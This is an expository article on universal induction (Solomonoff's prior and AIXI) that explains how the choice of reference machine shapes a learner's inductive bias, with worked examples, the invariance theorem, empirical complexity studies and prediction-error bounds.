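# Inductive bias in universal learning agents and its dependence on the reference machine

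## Programs as hypotheses, and the machine that runs them

A universal learning agent is a mathematical idealisation of a learner that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and treats every computer program as a possible description of them. Ray Solomonoff proposed the predictive half of the idea in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to a learner that also acts, called AIXI. Both constructions give short programs more weight than long ones. But a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so defining such a learner requires choosing a computer, and that choice favours some predictions over others before any data arrive. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that many regard this dependence as a main challenge for the theory.

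### Why data alone never fix a prediction

An unknown function maps each of the numbers 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and a learner has seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it also maps 0 to 0. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses this example to show that the observations alone do not support that guess. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could map to any of 19 values, so $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. Of these, $19^{15}$ map 0 to 0, and the same number map 0 to each of the other 18 values. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

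One rival to the obvious guess, the identity function, is the remainder when $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ is divided by 19. The product is zero at the three inputs already seen, so the formula fits them perfectly, but at 0 it gives 9 instead of 0. A statistician might prefer the identity because large families of functions fit small samples too easily, but this argument depends on which family we assign the rival to. The identity is one of the 361 straight lines $a_1x + a_0$. The rival is one of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, but it is also one of the 361 cubics that begin $x^3 - 4x^2$. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built this family of cubics around the data, but they argue that a reader who finds it contrived, and the straight lines natural, is already relying on a preference that the three observations did not supply.

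That preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one continuation of the data over another that fits the data equally well. A Bayesian learner's bias is in its prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before it sees data. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the prior is uniform over all $19^{19}$ functions, the three observations rule out most of them and leave the rest with equal weights. The probability of each value at 0 is still 1/19. Such a learner memorises what it has seen and learns nothing about anything else. The same count applies to a series of learning problems, so the learner cannot acquire a bias from experience either.

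Solomonoff proposed using programs as the hypotheses and a preference for short programs as the bias. Stating this exactly requires defining what a program is and what makes one short.

### Machines and self-delimiting programs

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) describes it as having an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank, and a head that scans one cell at a time and follows a finite list of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of internal state and scanned symbol, and specifies what the head does next (write, or move one cell left or right) and which state follows. The machine halts when no rule applies. Although this machine is simple, nobody has found a fixed procedure that a person could follow and a Turing machine could not, and Python,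 Lisp and the other general programming languages all compute the same class of functions as Turing machines.

A Turing machine's finite list of rules can be written as a string of bits, so one can number all Turing machines $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on. This allows for a universal machine, which can run every other machine's programs when given a suitable prefix. It reads the prefix, recovers the other machine's rules, and applies them to the bits that follow, much as a laptop emulates an old games console. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode the rules. The reference machine, written $U$, is the universal machine that a theorist fixes for measuring program length.

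For the probabilities to work, programs must also be self-delimiting, meaning that the machine can detect the end of a program from the bits it has read, without a blank or other end marker. No program is then the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property, so 0111010110 can be divided into them in only one way, as 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110. For every such set of strings, the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ is at most one, which is Kraft's inequality. For these four, the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac18 = 1$. Without the condition, the sum can diverge. Bédard gives the example of a machine that prints the same string whatever input it receives. All the inputs of any given length together add the same fixed amount to the sum, and there are infinitely many lengths.

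The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it on the reference machine:

$$K(x) = \min\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the 9s. The shortest program for the random digits is a print command followed by the digits themselves, since any shorter program would have to exploit a pattern, which random digits lack. The complexity $K$ of a string, an environment or a probability distribution is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A different reference machine gives different values of $K$, but by the invariance theorem the difference never exceeds a constant that does not depend on the string.

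No program can compute $K$. If one did, a second program could use it to search through all strings for the first whose complexity exceeds some bound $B$, and print that string. The second program has a fixed length apart from the number $B$, which takes roughly $2\log_2 B$ bits to encode, so for large $B$ the whole program is shorter than $B$ bits. This is a contradiction, because no program that short can print the string. One can still approach $K$ from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer and recording the length of the shortest that has printed the string so far. But one can't in general tell when the search has reached $K$, because a shorter program may still be running, and Turing proved that no general procedure decides whether a given program will ever halt.

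### The Solomonoff prior

A predictor needs probabilities for what comes next, and a single shortest program does not provide them. Solomonoff's device is to imagine the reference machine reading random bits, one coin flip after another, while it writes its output from left to right and never erases. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that this output begins with $x$. As a formula,

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\text{length}(p)},$$

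where the star means that anything may follow $x$, and the sum runs over minimal programs, those that no longer produce $x$ if one cuts off the last bit. The programs need not halt. To forecast that the next bit will be 1 after the data $x$, one divides $M(x1)$ by $M(x)$.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the same formula from an assumption that does not appear to favor short programs. They give every program of some large length $\ell$ the same weight, $2^{-\ell}$. A program that uses only its first $k$ bits occurs $2^{\ell-k}$ times among the programs of length $\ell$, once for each way of filling the unused bits, so its total weight is $2^{\ell-k} \times 2^{-\ell} = 2^{-k}$. Weighting long programs equally therefore favors short ones, and each further bit halves the weight. They count this as a justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler explanation. However,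 the weights are equal only across bit strings, and the machine determines what each bit string does.

They also say that the shortest program dominates the sum, so that $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. Bédard proves such a result, the coding theorem, for programs that halt after printing exactly $x$. But Sterkenburg points out that for programs whose output only has to begin with $x$, $2^{-\ell}$ can differ from $M(x)$ by more than any constant factor, where $\ell$ is the length of the shortest such program.

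$M$ is a semimeasure rather than a probability distribution, meaning that $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ add up to less than $M(x)$. The shortfall comes from programs that print $x$ and then run forever without further output, which contribute to $M(x)$ but to neither $M(x0)$ nor $M(x1)$. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two ways to read the missing probability, as a real chance that the sequence ends or as a defect in the predictor, and argues that the designer of an agent with more general goals than reward has to choose between them. For pure prediction, one can rescale $M$ to remove the shortfall, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that the rescaled version predicts just as well.

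There is a second way to write the prior. Number all the semimeasures that some program can approximate from below, $\nu_1, \nu_2$ and so on, and take a weighted sum that leaves none of them out:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x), \qquad w_i > 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i \le 1.$$

This is a universal mixture. $M$ has this form because the random input of the reference machine $U$ can be split into a prefix that selects a machine $T_i$ and the random bits that follow. The prefix for $T_i$ occurs with probability $2^{-\ell_i}$, where $\ell_i$ is its length. After reading it, $U$ behaves as $T_i$ would on random bits, and so produces strings with the probabilities of some semimeasure $\nu_i$. Summing over all the prefixes gives a mixture whose weights are determined by the prefix lengths. Conversely, according to *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), every universal mixture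 is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing the weights of a Bayesian prior over this class. A common choice of weights is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of the semimeasure $\nu$, and the resulting mixture agrees with $M$ up to a constant factor.

The mixture includes defective probability assignments, again because of the halting problem. Listing only the proper distributions would require a test that excludes every program that at some point stops producing output, and no such test exists. A list that includes those programs is easy to produce.

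$M$ cannot be computed either, for the same reason. One can run all programs in parallel, a few more steps of each per round, and add $2^{-\text{length}}$ to a running total whenever another minimal program is found to print $x$. The total approaches $M(x)$ from below, but one never knows how much remains to be added. Forecasts are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals, and the ratio can rise or fall as they grow. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure approaches the forecasts steadily from below. A different design would not avoid the problem, because no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. Given any computable predictor, one can write a program that computes its forecast at each step and then prints a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never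 comes to predict it successfully. Hilary Putnam made this argument in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a logic of induction.

### One update by hand

To illustrate the rule, consider only three programs on the reference machine. Suppose a 3-bit program prints 0 forever, a 5-bit program repeats the block 0001 forever, and a 9-bit program prints 0001 and then 1s forever. If the machine reads each program to the end before printing anything, the three programs have weights $2^{-3}$, $2^{-5}$ and $2^{-9}$, or 64, 16 and 1 parts in 512.

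| Program | Output | Share after 000 | Share after 0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0000000… | 64/81, about 79% | 0 |
| 5 bits | 00010001… | 16/81, about 20% | 16/17, about 94% |
| 9 bits | 00011111… | 1/81, about 1% | 1/17, about 6% |

After three 0s, all three programs still fit, and the learner assigns a probability of 79 per cent to a fourth 0. The fourth bit is a 1, which refutes the shortest program. Its weight drops to zero, however large it was, and the other two programs now share all the weight. They predict different fifth bits, and the learner assigns a probability of 94 per cent to a 0. The odds between them are still 16 to 1, as they were before any data, because both predicted every bit so far. Those odds come only from the four-bit difference in their lengths. If the fifth bit is a 1, only the longest program remains. The bias from program length therefore determines the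 forecast only until the data contradict it.

### From prediction to action

AIXI joins this kind of prediction to choice. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent performs an action and receives an observation together with a reward, a number between 0 and 1 in the version that *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations, with the rewards counted among the observations. An environment is a program that supplies, for every history and every action, probabilities for what the agent receives next. Since rewards may go on without end, a discount factor $\gamma$ below one shrinks the later ones, so that a reward $k$ cycles away counts for $\gamma^k$ of its face value. AIXI is the policy

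$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\big].$$

The bracket holds the discounted total of rewards, and $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ takes its average when policy $\pi$ interacts with environment $\nu$. The sum covers all environments that a program can approximate from below and weights each average by the simplicity of the environment. AIXI is the policy that maximizes the result. As the history grows, the weights change just as they did for the three programs: environments that gave the actual percepts a low probability lose weight, and refuted ones drop to zero. To choose an action, the agent looks ahead to the end of its lifetime or without limit, alternately taking the best of its own possible actions and averaging over the possible responses. AIXI is not a practical design, and *One Decade of Universal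 Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls it more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

AIXI is optimal in a precise but fairly narrow sense. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), another agent may collect more reward in a particular environment, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with these weights. This guarantee depends on the prior, which in turn depends on the reference machine $U$. $K(\nu)$ is a program length on $U$, $M$ describes the behaviour of $U$ on random input, and the mixture weights are determined by the lengths of prefixes that $U$ can decode. The definitions require only that $U$ be universal. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) follows the usual practice of noting that universal machines exist and fixing one. The mathematics so far allows a machine on which the second and third programs in the table swap lengths.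 On that machine, the same four bits of data would lead a learner to expect a 1 next, with a probability of 94 per cent.

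## How much a change of machine can alter complexity

In that example, exchanging the lengths of the 5-bit and 9-bit programs changes each length by four bits. A change of machine can alter complexities by far more, but never by more than the constant in the invariance theorem. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, credits the idea behind the theorem to Solomonoff and to Andrei Kolmogorov. Many authors, including Bédard, cite the theorem as their reason for dropping the machine from the notation and writing $K(x)$.

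### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines, and write $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ for the complexity of a string $x$ on each. Because $U$ is universal, there is a prefix $c$ that makes it imitate $V$, so that $U(cq) = V(q)$ for every program $q$. Now take $q$ to be the shortest program that prints $x$ on $V$. The program $cq$ prints $x$ on $U$, and its length is the length of $c$ plus $K_V(x)$. The shortest program for $x$ on $U$ cannot be longer than that. The same prefix works for every $q$, so its length does not depend on $x$. $V$ is universal too, and the same argument applies with the machines exchanged. Writing $c_{UV}$ for the length of the shortest prefix that makes $U$ imitate $V$, and $c_{VU}$ for the reverse, we have for every string $x$

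$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c_{UV} \qquad\text{and}\qquad K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c_{VU}.$$

This proves the theorem. The difference between the two complexities never exceeds the larger of $c_{UV}$ and $c_{VU}$.

These lengths are called compiler constants because the prefix acts as a compiler, translating one machine's programs for the other. In Bédard's example, the shortest Lisp program for a string can exceed the shortest Python program by at most the length of a Python interpreter written in Lisp. He grants that the constant may be large, but considers it irrelevant because it does not grow with the string.

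The theorem does not guarantee that two machines rank strings in the same order. Suppose that $x$ is simpler than $y$ on $U$. Moving to $V$ can raise the complexity of $x$ by up to $c_{VU}$ bits and lower that of $y$ by up to $c_{UV}$ bits. The order is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the two complexities on $U$ differ by more than $c_{UV} + c_{VU}$.

### A machine with a string built in

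The two constants can be very different. Let $S$ be the string produced by 1,000 coin tosses. Suppose a machine $V$ prints $S$ and halts if the first bit of its input is 0. If the first bit is 1, $V$ processes the rest of the input as $U$ would. $V$ is universal because any prefix that works on $U$ also works on $V$ with a 1 in front.

| String | Complexity on $U$ | Complexity on $V$ |
|---|---|---|
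| $S$ | about 1,000 bits | 1 bit |
| any other string $x$ | $K_U(x)$ | $K_U(x) + 1$ |

The figure for $S$ on $U$ comes from counting. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than $2^{990}$ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 1,024 of these strings has such a program, and a string chosen by coin tosses is very unlikely to be one of them. A program that copies out $S$ needs little more than 1,000 bits.

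$V$ can imitate $U$ with a one-bit prefix, but $U$ needs a prefix of at least 989 bits to imitate $V$. If that prefix were shorter, following it with a 0 would give a program for $S$ shorter than 990 bits. Better programming cannot reduce this number, since the prefix has to contain the information in $S$ in some form.

The same construction works for any finite set of strings. To make 1,024 chosen strings simple, a designer can have the machine read a 0 and then a 10-bit number that selects one of them. Each then has a complexity of at most 11 bits, however long or irregular it is, and every other string's complexity is one bit higher than on $U$. Kraft's inequality limits only how short the programs can be, because 1,024 different strings cannot all have self-delimiting programs of fewer than 10 bits. For the older version of complexity, which does not require programs to be self-delimiting,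 Gács notes that every string has complexity zero on some optimal machine.

The constant therefore depends on the machines but not on the string, and no single number bounds it for all pairs of machines. With a million coin tosses, it would have been about a million bits. Gauvrit, Zenil and Tegnér (2015), in *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition*, conclude that for short strings the choice of machine decides the result. This is compatible with Bédard's view of long strings, because once $U$ and $V$ are fixed, a difference of about 1,000 bits is only 0.1 per cent of the complexity of a random string a million bits long. But for any string of any length, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is one bit.

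### Universal machines and optimal machines

The proof relies on prefixes, but some machines that can reasonably be called universal lack them. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) note in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that definitions of universality vary in the literature. Their own requires a prefix for every machine, a property called universality by adjunction. *Influence tests I* (2009) calls machines with this property "optimal universal".

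Additive optimality is a weaker requirement that keeps only the conclusion of the theorem. A machine $U$ is additively optimal if, for every machine $T$, there is a constant such that $K_U(x)$ never exceeds $K_T(x)$ by more than that constant. The proof above shows that machines with prefixes are additively optimal, but some additively optimal machines lack such prefixes. To construct one, modify $U$ so that, whenever it would halt after reading an odd number of bits, it reads one more bit and ignores it. Complexities rise by at most one bit, so the new machine is still optimal, but all its halting programs now have even length. It cannot use a fixed prefix to imitate a machine whose programs are 0 and 10, because adding the same prefix to both would give one of them odd length.

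Some machines can carry out every computation but are not optimal. Bédard describes one, $W$, that accepts the program to be imitated only as a run of 1s, whose length is the program's number in a list of all bit strings. A 20-bit program then becomes a run of more than a million 1s. $W$ computes everything that $U$ does, but the length added by translation grows with the program, so no constant bounds it. The invariance theorem therefore does not hold for every machine that computes all computable functions.

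Wood and colleagues proved that a similar distinction applies to universal priors. They compared three definitions, namely Solomonoff priors, universal mixtures, and semimeasures that are merely dominant. A semimeasure $\delta$ is universally dominant if a program can approximate it from below and if, for every other such semimeasure $\mu$, there is a constant $a > 0$ with

$$\delta(x) \ge a\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for all } x.$$

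Dominance is the counterpart of additive optimality, because a factor of $2^{-k}$ in probability corresponds to $k$ extra bits of program.

Wood and colleagues prove that the first two are the same set of priors, for mixtures whose weights a program can approximate from below and leaving aside the value for the empty string. To turn a given mixture into a machine, they write each weight $w_i$ as a sum of powers of two, $2^{-k}$. The weights sum to at most one, so by Kraft's inequality each term $2^{-k}$ can have a separate prefix of length $k$, and a program can assign these prefixes as the terms appear. A machine that behaves as $T_i$ after any prefix belonging to $w_i$ then has the original mixture as its Solomonoff prior.

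Universally dominant semimeasures form a strictly larger set. Every universal mixture is dominant, since it is at least as large as each of its own terms. To disprove the converse, Wood and colleagues first show that every Solomonoff prior loses some probability after every string. For each program whose output begins with $x$, another program runs it and stops after printing as many bits as $x$ has. The second program is longer only by a fixed routine and a description of that number of bits, so programs that stop at $x$ always contribute a definite share of $M(x)$. Wood and colleagues then modify an arbitrary dominant semimeasure by setting the probability of each first bit to one half and halving the probability of every longer string. The result is still dominant, but it loses nothing at the first bit, so no universal machine has it as its Solomonoff prior. They note that the standard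 proofs that universal predictors converge to the truth use only dominance, and they leave open whether the additional properties of Solomonoff priors have any benefit.

### The constant between real languages

The machine $V$ is contrived. For languages designed for ordinary purposes, the size of the compiler constants depends heavily on how compactly the language encodes programs. *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity* (Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz, 2024) introduces IMP2, a small language with assignments, loops, conditionals and arithmetic, designed to serve as a reference machine, and proves that it is additively optimal. An IMP2 program begins by encoding the position of its text in a list of all valid texts. If the position takes $b$ bits to write, the encoding consists of $b$ 1s, a 0 and then those $b$ bits, for a total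 of $2b+1$ bits. The 1s and the 0 make it possible to tell where the position ends.

An instruction to store the number 5 in memory is number 1,405 in the list, which takes 21 bits to encode. A five-line loop that computes $5! = 5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1$ has a number with 90 decimal digits, which takes nearly 600 bits, though the loop prints only the six-bit string 111001. The compiler constant for imitating another machine on IMP2 is at most the length of an interpreter written in the language. Since an interpreter is much more elaborate than the factorial loop, a straightforward one would presumably take far more than 600 bits.

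Other languages are much more compact. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, a minimal language that writes functions directly as bits, has an interpreter for itself of roughly 200 bits. Its length gives an idea of how many bits it would take to imitate a similar language, although a self-interpreter does not translate between two different machines. A difference of 200 bits still changes the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of $2^{200}$, and 200 bits is far more than the length of the strings whose complexities researchers have compared across machines.

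### Output frequencies of small machines

Jean-Paul Delahaye, Hector Zenil and colleagues have tried to measure how much machines disagree about short strings. Their method uses the coding theorem, by which a string's complexity is close to $-\log_2$ of the probability that a random program prints it and halts. Instead of feeding random programs to one universal machine, they run a large number of small machines without input and count the outputs. For Turing machines with $n$ states and two symbols, the estimated probability of a string $s$ is

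$$D(n)(s) = \frac{\text{number of machines that halt with output } s}{\text{number of machines that halt}},$$

and $-\log_2 D(n)(s)$ is the estimate of its complexity.

In an early study, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences*, Delahaye and Zenil (2007) reported a strong correlation between the outputs of Turing machines and those of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change colour at once, each according to the colours of its neighbours. They hoped for a definition of complexity for short strings that would not depend on any constant.

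A broader comparison found much less agreement. Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, sampled 2,000 three-state Turing machines, 2,000 cellular automata and 2,000 tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. They cut the output of each Turing machine and cellular automaton after 100 steps into blocks of 4 to 7 bits. They then ranked the blocks by frequency, did the same for the tag systems, and compared the rankings with Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

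| Block length | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 bits | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

For blocks of 5 bits, Zenil and Delahaye's table gives two conflicting values for each pair, none above 0.30. They stress that some of the correlations are statistically significant, but most are close to zero. Comparing rankings may somewhat understate the agreement. In the cellular automata sample, 1111 and 0000 together make up 69 per cent of the four-bit blocks, and each of the other fourteen makes up between 1.6 and 3.3 per cent, so small fluctuations can reorder most of the list.

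The largest experiment compared machines of a single kind. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, covered all 26,559,922,791,424 Turing machines with five states and two symbols, using symmetries to avoid running every one and stopping each run after 500 steps. The calculation took 18 days on 25 processors and produced 99,608 different strings, including every string shorter than 12 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings. The order by frequency looks sensible. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 are the most frequent, 0101010 comes soon after, and strings such as 0010111 are at the bottom.

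Soler-Toscano and colleagues then compared these frequencies with those from the 11,019,960,576 four-state machines, which produce 1,832 strings. The four-state frequencies accounted for 99.23 per cent of the variation in the five-state frequencies, and Spearman's coefficient for the rankings was 0.93. A few very short strings account for much of the first figure, because frequencies fall from about 0.003 for 1011 to less than 0.000001 for 10111011. The rank correlation is better evidence, but the two sets of machines are not independent. Every four-state machine is also a five-state machine whose fifth state is never reached. The two rules of the unused state can take any of $22^2 = 484$ forms, so each four-state machine reappears 484 times, and these copies make up $(18/22)^8$, or about a fifth, of all five-state machines. Soler-Toscano and colleagues call the smaller set negligible in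 size, which is correct only if each four-state machine is counted once.

Gauvrit and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively stable when cellular automata replace Turing machines. Leyva-Acosta and colleagues tested this claim with IMP2. They ran all 2,199,020,109,825 programs of up to 40 bits, which took about 52 hours on a desktop computer and produced only 145 different strings, none longer than 7 bits. Correlations with the published Turing machine estimates varied widely depending on how much data they included. They conclude that the method is sensitive to the reference machine even when that machine is optimal and reasonably designed. IMP2 programs are long, though, so 40 bits may be too few for the frequencies to settle, and Leyva-Acosta and colleagues suggest that some languages need a larger set of programs than others. Within IMP2, the frequency estimates correlated strongly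 with the length of the shortest program found for each string.

Even close agreement among machines like these would be weak evidence about universal machines in general. Part of what they share does not depend on universality. *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017) reports that algorithmic probability accounts for up to 60 per cent of the bias towards simple strings even in models too weak to be universal. More importantly, small machines have no room for a built-in preference like that of $V$. There are about $2^{44.6}$ five-state machines, so 45 bits are enough to specify any one of them, and none can contain 1,000 random bits. There are only about $2^{988}$ machines with 62 states, so most 1,000-bit strings need a machine with at least 63 states to print them from a blank tape. An experiment that stops at five states therefore cannot include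 a machine like $V$.

Counting outputs over many machines does not remove the choice either. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) presents it as an advantage that the method requires fixing only a standard model of computation, rather than a particular universal machine, and leaves open whether the results are robust to a change of model. But the model determines which machines count as small. If every machine had an instruction to write $S$ and halt, the model could still express every computation, and $S$ would be among its most frequent outputs. One could rule out that instruction by requiring short compilers in both directions between the new model and the usual ones, but this would assume that the usual ones are the right standard.

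## What the machine changes for a learner that only predicts

The compiler constant limits how much the complexity of a string can differ between two machines. It also limits how much worse one machine's predictions can be than another's in total, but it places almost no limit on any single prediction.

### The regret bound

We can compare predictors by their log loss. If a learner gave probability $p$ to the bit that then occurs, its log loss on that bit is $\log_2(1/p)$. The loss is one bit for a forecast of 1/2, ten bits for a forecast of 1/1024, and zero for certainty in the right bit. The probability $\xi(x)$ that a predictor $\xi$ gives to a string $x$ is the product of its successive forecasts, so its losses on $x$ add up to $\log_2(1/\xi(x))$. The regret of $\xi$ relative to another predictor $\nu$ is the loss of $\xi$ minus the loss of $\nu$, which is $\log_2(\nu(x)/\xi(x))$.

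Now let $\xi$ be a mixture that gives $\nu$ the weight $w$. Since a mixture is at least as large as each of its own terms, $\xi(x) \ge w\,\nu(x)$, and

$$\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{w}.$$

This is the whole proof, as Sterkenburg presents it. It requires no assumptions about where the data come from and holds for every string of every length.

The reference machine affects the regret bound through $w$. If the shortest prefix that selects $\nu$ on a machine $U$ has $\ell$ bits, $\nu$ has a weight of at least $2^{-\ell}$ in the Solomonoff prior of $U$, so the regret is at most $\ell$ bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the bound in this form and notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make it arbitrarily large.

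The three-program learner from the first section is a small example of this effect. Suppose the data are 00011, so that only the 9-bit program is right. The learner gave the fourth bit a probability of 17/81 and the fifth 1/17, for a total loss of $\log_2 81$, or about 6.3 bits. On the machine that swaps the lengths of the second and third programs, the correct program starts with a share of 16/81, and the total loss is about 2.3 bits. The loss falls by four bits, exactly as much as the program's length.

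The same argument applies to two universal priors. Let $M_U$ and $M_V$ be the Solomonoff priors of machines $U$ and $V$. Each is one of the semimeasures in the other's mixture, so on any data $M_U$ loses at most $c_{UV}$ bits more than $M_V$, and $M_V$ loses at most $c_{VU}$ bits more than $M_U$. For example, if $V$ is the machine with 1,000 coin tosses built in, its learner loses at most one bit more than the learner on $U$ on any data. If the data are those 1,000 tosses, the learner on $U$ loses about 1,000 bits and the learner on $V$ loses at most one.

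A bound on a learner's loss also limits its mistakes. Whenever the learner considers the wrong bit more likely, its loss is more than one bit, so it makes fewer than $\ell$ such mistakes on a sequence that an $\ell$-bit program prints. For a finite class of sequences with equal weights, the limit is the base-two logarithm of the size of the class, and *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that this limit cannot be lowered. For example, suppose the class has 1,024 sequences, one for each possible opening of ten bits. Whatever the learner guesses at each step, half of the remaining sequences continue with the other bit, so there is one sequence on which it guesses all ten bits wrong.

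### Solomonoff's error bound

Log loss compares a predictor with a rival. Solomonoff's own bound, which he published in 1978, instead compares the forecasts with the true probabilities. Suppose that a computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates the data and has weight $w$ in the mixture. On average over data from $\mu$, the total regret relative to $\mu$ is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, or $\ln(1/w)$ in natural units. This total is a sum over steps. If the true probability of a 0 at some step is $p$ and the learner's forecast is $q$, the expected extra loss at that step is at least $2(p-q)^2$ in natural units, a fact known as Pinsker's inequality. Adding up the steps and dividing by two gives

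$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<n}) - \mu(0\mid x_{<n})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln\frac1w \;\approx\; 0.35\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<n}$ stands for the bits before the $n$th. The last step uses the fact that $w$ is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, up to a constant factor. For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the sum over an infinite sequence is then at most about 35. A forecast that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds 0.01, so the learner should expect no more than about 3,500 misses of that size or larger.

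These are averages, and an unlucky run of data could produce more error. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that a large excess is unlikely. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. Its expected total is at most $\ln(1/w)$, and the probability of exceeding this bound by $c$ or more is at most $e^{-c/2}$. For $c = 20$, that is about one in 22,000.

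A learner that must act on its forecasts, for instance by naming the next bit, also stays close to the best possible performance. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) proves that the square root of the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w)}$ greater than the square root of the expected number for a predictor that knows $\mu$. If a 100-bit source is so noisy that even the informed predictor makes a million mistakes in expectation, the learner makes at most about 24,000 more. If the informed predictor makes only finitely many mistakes, so does the learner, as Hutter had already proved in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

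The reference machine affects all of these bounds only through $w$, and so through $K(\mu)$. Moving from $U$ to $V$ can raise $K(\mu)$ by up to $c_{VU}$ bits, and so Solomonoff's bound by up to $0.35\,c_{VU}$. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* plays down this change because reasonable machines have compiler constants of reasonable size, but this leaves open which machines are reasonable.

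Solomonoff's bound requires a computable source, but the regret bound does not, and Hutter uses it to cover some uncomputable sources. One example is a coin whose probability of heads is a number that no program can compute. No hypothesis in the mixture matches this coin exactly. But a simple computable predictor that averages over all possible biases has an expected regret, relative to the true probabilities, that grows only like half the logarithm of the number of tosses. $M$ loses at most a constant number of bits more than this predictor, so it learns the coin's bias too.

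### A confident error after twenty 0s

A learner can satisfy all these bounds and still be almost certain of something false at a moment chosen in advance. To construct one, mix the ordinary prior half and half with certainty in a single sequence, twenty 0s followed by 1s forever:

$$B(x) = \tfrac12 M(x) + \tfrac12 D(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is an opening of that sequence and 0 otherwise. $B$ is itself the Solomonoff prior of a universal machine, built like the one with 1,000 coin tosses, except that an initial 0 makes it print twenty 0s and then 1s without end.

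Suppose $M$ gives long runs of 0s a probability of about $2^{-5}$, or 1/32. After twenty 0s, the first term of $B$ is about 1/64 and the second is 32/64, so the special sequence holds about 32/33 of the weight. The next bit of the special sequence is 1, and $M$ gives a 1 very little probability at this point, so $B$ predicts a 1 with probability about 0.97. Now suppose the next bit is another 0.

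| Data | Loss of $M$ | Loss of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| first twenty 0s | 5.00 bits | 0.96 bits |
| twenty-first 0 | about 0 | 5.04 bits |
| total | 5.00 bits | 6.00 bits |

$B$ loses about five bits on that step, but its total regret relative to $M$ is one bit, as the weight of one half requires. $B$ was four bits ahead by the twentieth 0, because it had put half its weight on those 0s from the start and so predicted them much better than $M$. The twenty-first 0 rules out the special sequence, and from then on $B$ makes exactly the same forecasts as $M$.

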